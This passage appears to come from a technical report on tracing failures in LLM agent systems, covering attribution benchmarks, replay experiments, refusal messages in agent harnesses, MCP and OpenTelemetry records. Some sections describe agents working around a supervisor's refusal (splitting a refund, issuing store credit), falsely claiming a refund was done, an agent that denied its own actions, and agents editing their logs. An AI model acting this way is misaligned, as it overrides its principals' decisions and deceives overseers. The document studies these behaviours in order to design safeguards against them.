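Deng and colleagues tested the three original methods, four newer ones and their own, DeFA, with the same models. These are some of the results with GLM-5.2:

| Method | Right agent | Right step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| ErrorProbe, the best of the newer methods at finding the step | 59.8% | 43.5% | 65.2% |
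| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

DeFA's main advantage is in locating the exact step. A single reading of the whole log comes within three steps of the marked error almost as often as DeFA does, which may be enough for a person who will read that part of the log anyway.

With simple prompting, stronger models score close to what GLM-5.2 achieved with DeFA. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several this way in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Claude Opus 5 found the right step in 51% of the algorithm-built teams' runs and 36% of the hand-designed team's, and GPT-5.6 Terra did about as well. But the percentages for the hand-designed team are consistent with a test set of only 28 runs, in which case a single run would shift them by almost four points. *CatchBench* (2026), which used the all-at-once method, also found that current models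 miss the decisive step in about half of runs.

### How DeFA traces an error

DeFA tries to separate the mistake from its later consequences by working out which steps relied on which. It does this from the log alone, without running anything again:

1. A language model shortens very long steps, keeping the facts, their sources and who did what.
2. The model works out how this team of agents passes on work. An ordinary program then links each tool request to its result and each assignment to the step that carried it out.
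3. DeFA divides a long log into segments. The model reads one segment in detail alongside summaries of the others.
4. The model adds a link wherever a later step uses something from an earlier one, such as a retrieved number in a calculation. Together, the links form a dependency graph.
5. The model lists every step that may have broken a requirement of the task or left out something necessary.
6. For each suspect, the model traces back to where the information came from and forward to the steps that repeated, worsened or corrected the problem. This can add new suspects.
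7. The model compares the suspects. For each one, it judges whether a correct alternative was available at that point and whether taking it would have saved the run.

When Deng and colleagues removed the error-tracing links from the method's last step but left the same suspects in place, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. The method still performs poorly on long logs, finding the right step in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130 steps.

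DeFA scored much higher, 80.3%, on 300 runs from a successor benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, which contains 12,326 failed runs. Researchers made each one by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then injecting one error, so they know which step caused the failure. But an injected error may stand out for reasons unrelated to the task. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that weighs the words in each step and never compares one step with another. It found the error in all 311 runs of one agent system, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of them.

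DeFA's models were not trained on these labels, and Xu and Gao found that untrained models relied little on such cues, so the 80.3% is probably not just an artefact. The lower score on Who&When is still the better guide to mistakes that agents make on their own.

### When the tool returned the wrong value

The definition of a decisive error works well when an agent misuses good information. Deng and colleagues describe a Who&When run in which the agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings and reported five instead of six. The middle column below shows what happened, and the right-hand column shows an invented version in which a tool fails silently.

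| Step | Real run | Invented version |
|---|---|---|
| 12: WebSurfer, the browsing agent, fetches a ranking | The table is complete. *Demon Slayer* is tenth, with *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. | The tool drops the row for *Demon Slayer* without an error, so *Wonder Woman 1984* appears to be tenth. |
| 16: Assistant compares the rankings | It leaves out *Demon Slayer* and counts *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten. | It correctly reads the first ten films in the table. |
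| 19: The team answers | Five | Five |

In the real run, the experts blamed Assistant at step 16, and so did DeFA. Assistant had the right table and misread it.

In the invented version, it's unclear whom to blame. WebSurfer opened the right page and Assistant read what it received. If "erroneous" means that an agent acted unreasonably, no step qualifies and the run has no decisive error. If it only means that a step's content was wrong, the decisive error is step 12, because restoring the missing row would have led to the answer six. The label would then be "WebSurfer, step 12", the same as if WebSurfer had opened the wrong page. Someone might also blame Assistant for not checking a second source, but by that standard it would be a mistake to trust any table without checking it.

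Neither Who&When nor its successor, *Who&When Pro*, has a separate label for a faulty tool. A Who&When label consists of an agent and a step, so a tool's fault can be attributed only to whichever participant the log records at that step. In the published data for *Who&When Pro*, the label also includes a failure mode. One mode is a tool parameter or invocation error, but it covers only bad calls by an agent, not bad results from correct calls. According to Xu and Gao, the benchmark's creators injected each error by adding an instruction to an agent's prompt. A wrong value from a tool is therefore never the correct answer in *Who&When Pro*.

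Because of this gap, a method could find every decisive error in these benchmarks and still attribute every silent tool failure to an agent. In the study of shell commands on Windows described earlier, a model given only the transcripts attributed nearly every failure to the agent's model.

Failure labels can include causes outside the agent. *Verifying the Verifiers* separates an agent's failures from defects in its assigned task on a software engineering benchmark. Human annotators agreed closely on this distinction (0.929 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The best automated judge, which could run code and tests itself, reached 0.833 agreement with them. Weaker judges too often attributed the agent's failures to the task. A judge therefore needs evidence as well as a category for outside causes to label failures correctly.

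### Several root causes, or none

Even when every tool works, experts may not agree on which steps to blame. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently examine 289 failed runs. The experts could mark any number of steps, and for each one they explained what was wrong and what the agent should have done.

| Who marked the step | Share of all marked steps |
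|---|---|
| All three experts | 16.2% |
| Two experts | 27.8% |
| One expert | 56.1% |

Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of a good plan. One expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept going straight to writing code. If an agent starts with code and the code has a bug, the first expert would say the run went wrong when the agent started coding, and the second would say it went wrong later, at the bug.

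These figures don't show how often the experts would have disagreed about the single decisive error. A strict expert may have flagged many small mistakes that the others saw but considered harmless. Still, when only one expert in three objects to a step, a benchmark that accepts only one answer will sometimes score a reasonable diagnosis as wrong.

In and colleagues therefore rank steps by how many experts marked them, and score a model by how well its own ranking matches. On runs by a hand-designed team, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for random guessing. They conclude that models did badly on Who&When because of its single-answer labels, not a lack of ability. This is only partly convincing, because their score gives credit for partial matches and so can't be compared with exact accuracy. Accuracy on Who&When has also more than doubled since then with the same labels,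 so the earlier models and methods must have been partly responsible for the low accuracy.

The definition can also fail to pick out any step. Suppose an agent refunds the wrong amount and then emails the wrong customer. Correcting either mistake alone leaves a failed run, so neither is decisive. In such cases, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the mistake whose correction would reduce the failure most, but a developer who fixes only that step will still have a broken agent.

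In other runs, the agent does nothing irreversible but gives up. Naagarajan and Streif examined 596 failed customer-service runs by a small Llama model and looked for the first change to the database that put the goal out of reach. They found one in only 66 runs (11.1%). In the rest, the agent could still have succeeded when it stopped, and they labelled the point where it gave up as the decisive step by convention. In three groups of runs where agents often gave up this way, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time.

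The share of failures with an irreversible step varies widely, and was 87.4% for GPT-4.1 in a set of telecom tasks. But when any of several corrections could rescue a run, or no single one could, a list of possible causes with a proposed fix for each is more useful than a single "root cause".

### Why one successful rerun proves little

All the methods above use the log to infer what would have happened if a step had been different. A more direct test is to go back to that step, change it and let the agent continue. If the run now succeeds, that doesn't prove the step caused the failure. Kraishan's experiments showed that identical runs often end differently, so the second run might have succeeded even without the change.

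*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured how often this happens. Its agents worked in a simulated back office for an online retailer, where the researchers could restore the exact state before any step. When the researchers returned to a random step of a failed run and repeated the agent's original action, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. So an investigator who makes an irrelevant change and reruns once has more than a one in four chance of an apparent cure. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one apparent cure in four attempts is about 73% (1 − 0.723⁴).

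Canale and Soulis therefore compared each correction with a control. They let the agent continue five times after the corrected action and five times after its original action at the same step. In one run, a customer was owed compensation for late deliveries, and the agent failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Thirteen models each proposed one correction. These are three of them:

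| Step | Proposed action | Successes with the correction | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Look up a particular order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 42 | Change the amount of a refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 43 | Send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A single rerun from step 42 would probably have succeeded without any correction, and reruns with the proposed correction succeeded less often. The evidence that the correction at step 43 helped is much stronger. If the new email had made no difference, there would have been only about a 1 in 42 chance of so many of the successes coming from corrected reruns. For step 34, the chance is 1 in 12, which is weak evidence at best. If both effects are real, the run had at least two steps where one change could save it. Under the definition, step 34 would count as the cause of the failure because it comes first, even though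 the correction there worked less often.

A successful repair also doesn't prove that the repaired step was the original cause. Correcting the final email can rescue a run even if the agent got it wrong because it had misread something earlier. Canale and Soulis accept this and say their score measures effective corrections rather than root causes.

Replay is especially unreliable when tools fail at random. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) used a fixed program in place of a model, and saved and restored the state of a test environment at 24 points. With a 5% chance of tool failure, the restored run differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases, and with a 20% chance, it differed in 20. The saved copies were identical by every check, but they left out the position of the random number generator that decided when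 a tool would fail. When the researchers saved that too, all 24 runs matched.

Five copies restored from the same point agreed with each other every time, so only a comparison with the original run revealed the problem. The final outcome was also the same in every case, but the program always retried in a fixed way, and a model might react differently to a different set of tool failures.

When a tool fails silently, a rerun may remove the real cause by accident. For example, a search tool might drop a row in the original run but work properly in the rerun. If the investigator also told the agent to be more careful, they may wrongly credit that instruction for the improvement. Repeating the original action as a control would help, because the tool would usually work then too, even without the new instruction.

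An investigator can also test the tool directly by changing its result instead of the agent's action. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) is a system that can make either change and then compares the outcomes of many continuations. In the invented film example, an investigator could restore the missing row at step 12 and see whether the team answers six more often than with the faulty table. A second set of runs could keep the faulty table but have Assistant consult another source. If both changes help, the tool's result caused the failure and the agent could have prevented it. Whether Assistant should have checked is a separate question that depends partly on how much effort an extra check would have taken.

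## What refusals, tool results and logs need to record

To rerun a failed task with and without a correction, an investigator needs a copy of the whole system from before the failure. A shop investigating a missing refund has no such copy, and each rerun could pay the customer again, so it has to rely on what the harness and the payment service recorded at the time. Two standards now cover part of these records, one for tool results and one for logs. Neither has a field for who refused a call, how many times the software tried, or whether the action eventually took effect.

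### Naming who refused

Joshi's catalogue of harness decisions includes a rule that the refusal text the model reads must name who or what refused the call and make clear that the action didn't happen. If the refusal comes from a fixed prohibition, the text should also forbid workarounds.

A bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds because the model sees it as just another obstacle. An agent that can't open a file should often look for another source. But if a supervisor has turned down a $48 refund, the same persistence does harm, because the agent might split the amount into two smaller refunds or issue store credit instead.

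Joshi's harness distinguishes 13 ways in which a tool call can end, and some of them look like refusals although nobody refused. If the user closes the chat while an approval request is still open, for example, the model learns that the call didn't run, that nobody refused it, and that it may ask again. Applied to the shop, the rules might produce these texts:

| What happened | What the model reads |
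|---|---|
| A supervisor clicked "deny". | A supervisor refused this refund. No money moved. Do not issue it another way. |
| No supervisor was on duty. | Nobody was available to approve this refund. Nobody refused it, and no money moved. |
| The approval request closed before anyone answered. | Nobody refused this refund, and no money moved. You may ask again. |
| The harness crashed during the call. | The outcome of this refund is unknown. Check before you send another. |

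The last text can't promise that nothing happened, because the harness doesn't know.

An inaccurate message misleads investigators as well as the agent. Joshi describes a case in which the harness shuts down while an approval request is still open. As it closes, it answers the request with "cancel", which the model later interprets as a refusal. If the request was for a refund, someone investigating why it was never issued might blame a supervisor who never saw the request.

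### How Joshi tested the rule

Joshi triggered the refusal paths in the harness and found that every refusal message included its source and a statement that the action hadn't happened. But the tests replaced the model with a script that replays prepared replies, so they don't show whether a real model behaves better after reading these messages.

Joshi doesn't settle whether models retry a refused action in another form, and writes that the refusal text can discourage this but can't prevent it. To limit such retries, the harness ends the agent's turn after several refusals, though Joshi chose the number without evidence. A direct test would give real models the same refusals, once as "denied" and once with the source named, and count the workarounds. Until someone runs it, the case for naming the source rests mainly on the argument that an agent can't respond correctly to a refusal it can't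 identify, which seems strong enough to justify an extra sentence in the message.

The evidence also comes from a single harness, which Joshi built and scored against Joshi's own 30-item checklist. The harness met 11 items, including the one on refusals, and did not meet 14. Joshi didn't test the other five.

### Timeouts, interruptions and crashes

When a command exceeds its time limit, Joshi's rule allows the harness either to kill the command and report that it did so, or to let the command continue in the background and report when it ends. Joshi's harness did neither in the three-second timeout test described earlier.

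The records of interrupted commands were just as misleading. Joshi pressed Ctrl-C four seconds into a 30-second command. In all three runs, the harness immediately reported in the tool result that the command had been "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and completed its side effect. The harness then exited with code 0, so there was no sign of the interruption in the exit code.

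The harness also uses the same fixed sentence for calls that never started and calls that it aborted partway. An agent can safely repeat a call that never started, but repeating an aborted one may duplicate a side effect.

For crashes, it matters when the harness writes each log entry. Joshi's rule is to log any call with side effects before the tool starts, and to log its result before showing it to anyone. When Joshi killed the harness during a command, the log therefore contained a call without a result. After the restart, in all three runs, the model was told that the outcome was unknown and that it should check. If the harness had logged only finished calls, the log would have had no record of this one. A power cut could still erase the latest entries, because the harness hands each entry to the operating system without forcing it onto the disk.

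Logs also need an accurate count of attempts. Joshi simulated a model provider that was always overloaded, and the harness sent it 18 requests in six rounds of three. The log recorded "after 3 attempts" because one part of the harness counted only its own attempts while another part kept restarting it. The same mistake in a payment tool would leave 15 payment requests out of the log.

Finally, each error needs a code in the log as well as a message on the screen. In about three weeks of one person's use, Joshi counted 43 errors that the harness had displayed but logged without a code, so their causes are now unknown.

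### What a tool result contains

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. The harness sends each call to a server, a program that offers one or more tools, and the server returns the result. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, defines two ways to report a failure:

- **Tool execution errors** cover problems such as an invalid date or a failed request to an outside service. The server returns an ordinary result with the flag `isError` set to true and an explanation in text. The harness should pass this to the model.
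- **Protocol errors** cover malformed requests, calls to tools that don't exist, and faults in the server. The harness may pass these to the model but doesn't have to. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for developers, describes a protocol error as one "the model never sees".

The flag has only two values, so it can't distinguish a declined refund from an outage or a half-finished batch. The explanatory text can, but the tool's developer decides what to write there. A second field, `resultType`, can have the value "complete" even when the call failed, as it does in the specification's example of a failed call. The value means only that the server needs no further input.

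There is also no standard field for missing data. A server's list of tools can include a marker for the next page, but the results of a tool call have no equivalent. Developers can fill this gap with an output schema, an optional description of the fields that a result must contain. Schemas could require the shop's order search to return the total number of orders, and its refund tool to return a status such as "pending" or "succeeded". The harness should then check each result against the schema, which would catch a missing status but not a false one.

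The specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call. The harness handles the denial before the server receives anything, so a supervisor's refusal never appears in a server's result. The harness therefore has to write the refusal text, and the protocol has no field for recording who refused.

A timeout raises a similar problem, because it means only that the harness stopped waiting. Under the general rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026), developers should make local errors impossible to mistake for errors from the other side. That distinction matters for a refund, because the next step depends on whether the payment service rejected it or hasn't responded. The protocol has no standard codes for common local errors, although future versions may define some.

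### What the tool hints can tell an agent

An MCP tool can also carry optional hints that it only reads data, that it may destroy something, or that it is idempotent. Model Context Protocol documentation for C# developers defines an idempotent tool as one that has no additional effect when called again with the same arguments. Without a hint, the harness should assume that a tool which changes things may be destructive and that repeating a call may have a further effect.

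A tool's developer can get these hints wrong or misstate them on purpose. According to a newer version of the Model Context Protocol documentation for C#, the hints are not guaranteed to describe a tool faithfully, and the specification requires harnesses to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server.

Even an accurate hint describes the tool in general, not the outcome of a particular call. If the refund tool is idempotent, the agent can safely repeat an identical call after a timeout, but it still doesn't know whether the first refund went through. "The same arguments" would also include the idempotency key, if the tool takes one, so the hint doesn't cover a retry with a new key.

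An interest group in the Model Context Protocol project counts six independent proposals to change the hints. It is also considering whether individual results should carry annotations, which could include facts about a single call.

### What OpenTelemetry records about a call

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and end time. The project publishes conventions for naming a span's fields, including conventions for AI agents. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the agent conventions moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and had no official release there by August 21, so they may still change.

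The pre-move version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires a tool call's span to record the type of operation and, if the call ended in an error, the type of error. It recommends recording the tool's name and the call's identifier. The arguments and the result are opt-in, so the software leaves them out unless someone turns them on. The result field is meant only for successful calls.

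With the default settings, the shop's log might therefore show that the refund tool ran for 1.2 seconds without an error. It wouldn't show the amount, the order or the payment service's reply.

The type of error is a short label such as "timeout" or "500". For MCP tools the label can be even less specific. In a bug report for FastMCP, a toolkit for building MCP servers, the developer strawgate explains that every result with `isError` set to true gets the label "tool_error", so a declined refund and an outage look the same. At the time, FastMCP didn't record the type of error at all.

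| Fact about a call | MCP tool result | OpenTelemetry tool span |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | In the request, not in the result | Opt-in |
| Data that the tool returned | Yes | Opt-in, for successful calls |
| Whether it ended in an error | True or false | A label for the type of error |
| Start and end times | No field | Yes |
| Who refused | Only if the text mentions it | No field |
| Attempt number | No field | No field |
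| Idempotency key | Only if the tool takes one as an argument | Only if the span includes the arguments |
| Whether the action later took effect | No field | No field |

Developers can add their own fields to a span, and probably should for payments. But a refused call may not produce a span, because the span describes a tool's execution and the tool never ran.

### Diagnosing a missing refund

Suppose the shop's customer reads "I've refunded $48 to your card" and has received nothing two weeks later. There are at least nine possible causes. The shop's investigator looks at three pieces of evidence in turn:

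1. **The status code.** The harness's log shows that the payment service answered the refund call with a 200.
2. **The invocation record.** The harness and the payment service each have an entry for the call. Both show $48 for the kettle order, the same key, a single attempt that lasted one second, and no refusal.
3. **The read-back.** The investigator asks the payment service for the refund's current status. It is "pending", because the shop's balance is too low.

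| Possible cause | After the status code | After the invocation record | After the read-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never requested a refund. | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| The parser dropped the request. | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| A person, a rule or the system refused it. | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| The request timed out and never ran. | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
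| The agent chose the wrong order or amount. | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| The request changed on the way. | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| The 200 response contained an error. | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
| The refund succeeded, but the bank hasn't credited the customer. | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
| The refund is pending or has failed. | Possible | Possible | Confirmed |

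The investigator needs both entries to rule out a change to the request in transit. The harness's entry shows what it sent, and the payment service's entry shows what arrived. With only the harness's entry, the investigator couldn't tell whether the service had received a different amount or order number.

The shop now knows that it has to top up its balance, but not why the agent told the customer that the refund was complete. To explain that, the record must also include the exact result that the harness gave the model. If the result contained the word "pending", the agent made a bad decision about what to report. If the refund tool had reduced the service's reply to "ok", nothing in the result showed the agent that the refund was pending, and the shop should fix the tool.

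### When there is no status code

If the log contains no status code for the refund, any of the first four causes in the table is possible. The attempt number, the key and the identity of whoever or whatever refused then matter more, because readers can use the invocation record to tell most of those causes apart.

| What the invocation record contains | What it means | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
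| No entry for a refund | The agent never requested one, or the parser dropped the request. | The model's raw reply, which contains the request only if the parser dropped it |
| A refusal by a supervisor | No refund went out, and the agent's message was false. | What the refusal text told the model |
| An approval request that nobody answered | No refund went out, but nobody objected to it. | Whether a supervisor approves it now |
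| Three attempts with one key, all timed out | The refund may have run, may still run, or may never run. | The refund's status at the payment service |

The first row holds only if the harness logs each call before it starts. Otherwise, a crash during the refund would also leave no entry.

In the last row, a read-back that shows the refund confirms it went through. If the read-back shows no refund, the shop should retry with the original key, provided the service still honours it. If the record showed three different keys, the shop would have to find out what happened to each attempt before sending another.

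This kind of diagnosis doesn't depend on a model's guess from the transcript, which the Who&When results show is often wrong.

### Who writes the record

Any of this evidence can be wrong, including the status code and the read-back. Two records are better evidence than one when different programs wrote them, because a single bug is less likely to affect both.

An agent's own account of its actions is the weakest evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had falsely denied what it had done. A log is no more reliable than the agent's account if the agent writes or can edit it. Joshi requires the harness to store saved permissions in a file that the model can't change in any mode, and the same precaution makes sense for invocation records. The payment service's record is better still, since the agent normally can't alter it.

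The harness could also compare the agent's closing message with the log. This would catch a message about a refund that the agent never requested, but not the pending refund, because the agent did make that call and it returned a 200. Joshi tried ten other harnesses and found none that checks, as the agent works, whether each claim matches a tool call. Joshi didn't record their versions, so some may have added such a check since.

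### What full records cost

OpenTelemetry leaves out inputs and outputs by default because they are often large and may contain personal data, and because the people who maintain a system shouldn't necessarily be able to read its customers' messages. For production systems, the conventions recommend storing sensitive or large content separately, with its own access controls, and keeping only a reference in the span.

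Many logging systems also save money by keeping only a sample of spans. A sample is enough to measure how fast a tool usually responds, but the record of a missing refund may be among the discarded spans. A shop could sample its searches and still keep a short entry for every refund, with the order number, amount, key, attempts, times, status and who or what refused it, if anything did. The entry doesn't need the customer's name or the text of the conversation.

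Searches are harder to record. A cut-off order history can lead to a wrong refund, but keeping every result in full would copy much of the customer database into the log. A more compact option is to record how many orders the search returned and how many exist. If the service reports the true total, an entry such as "20 of 31" would show that 11 orders were missing without storing any orders.
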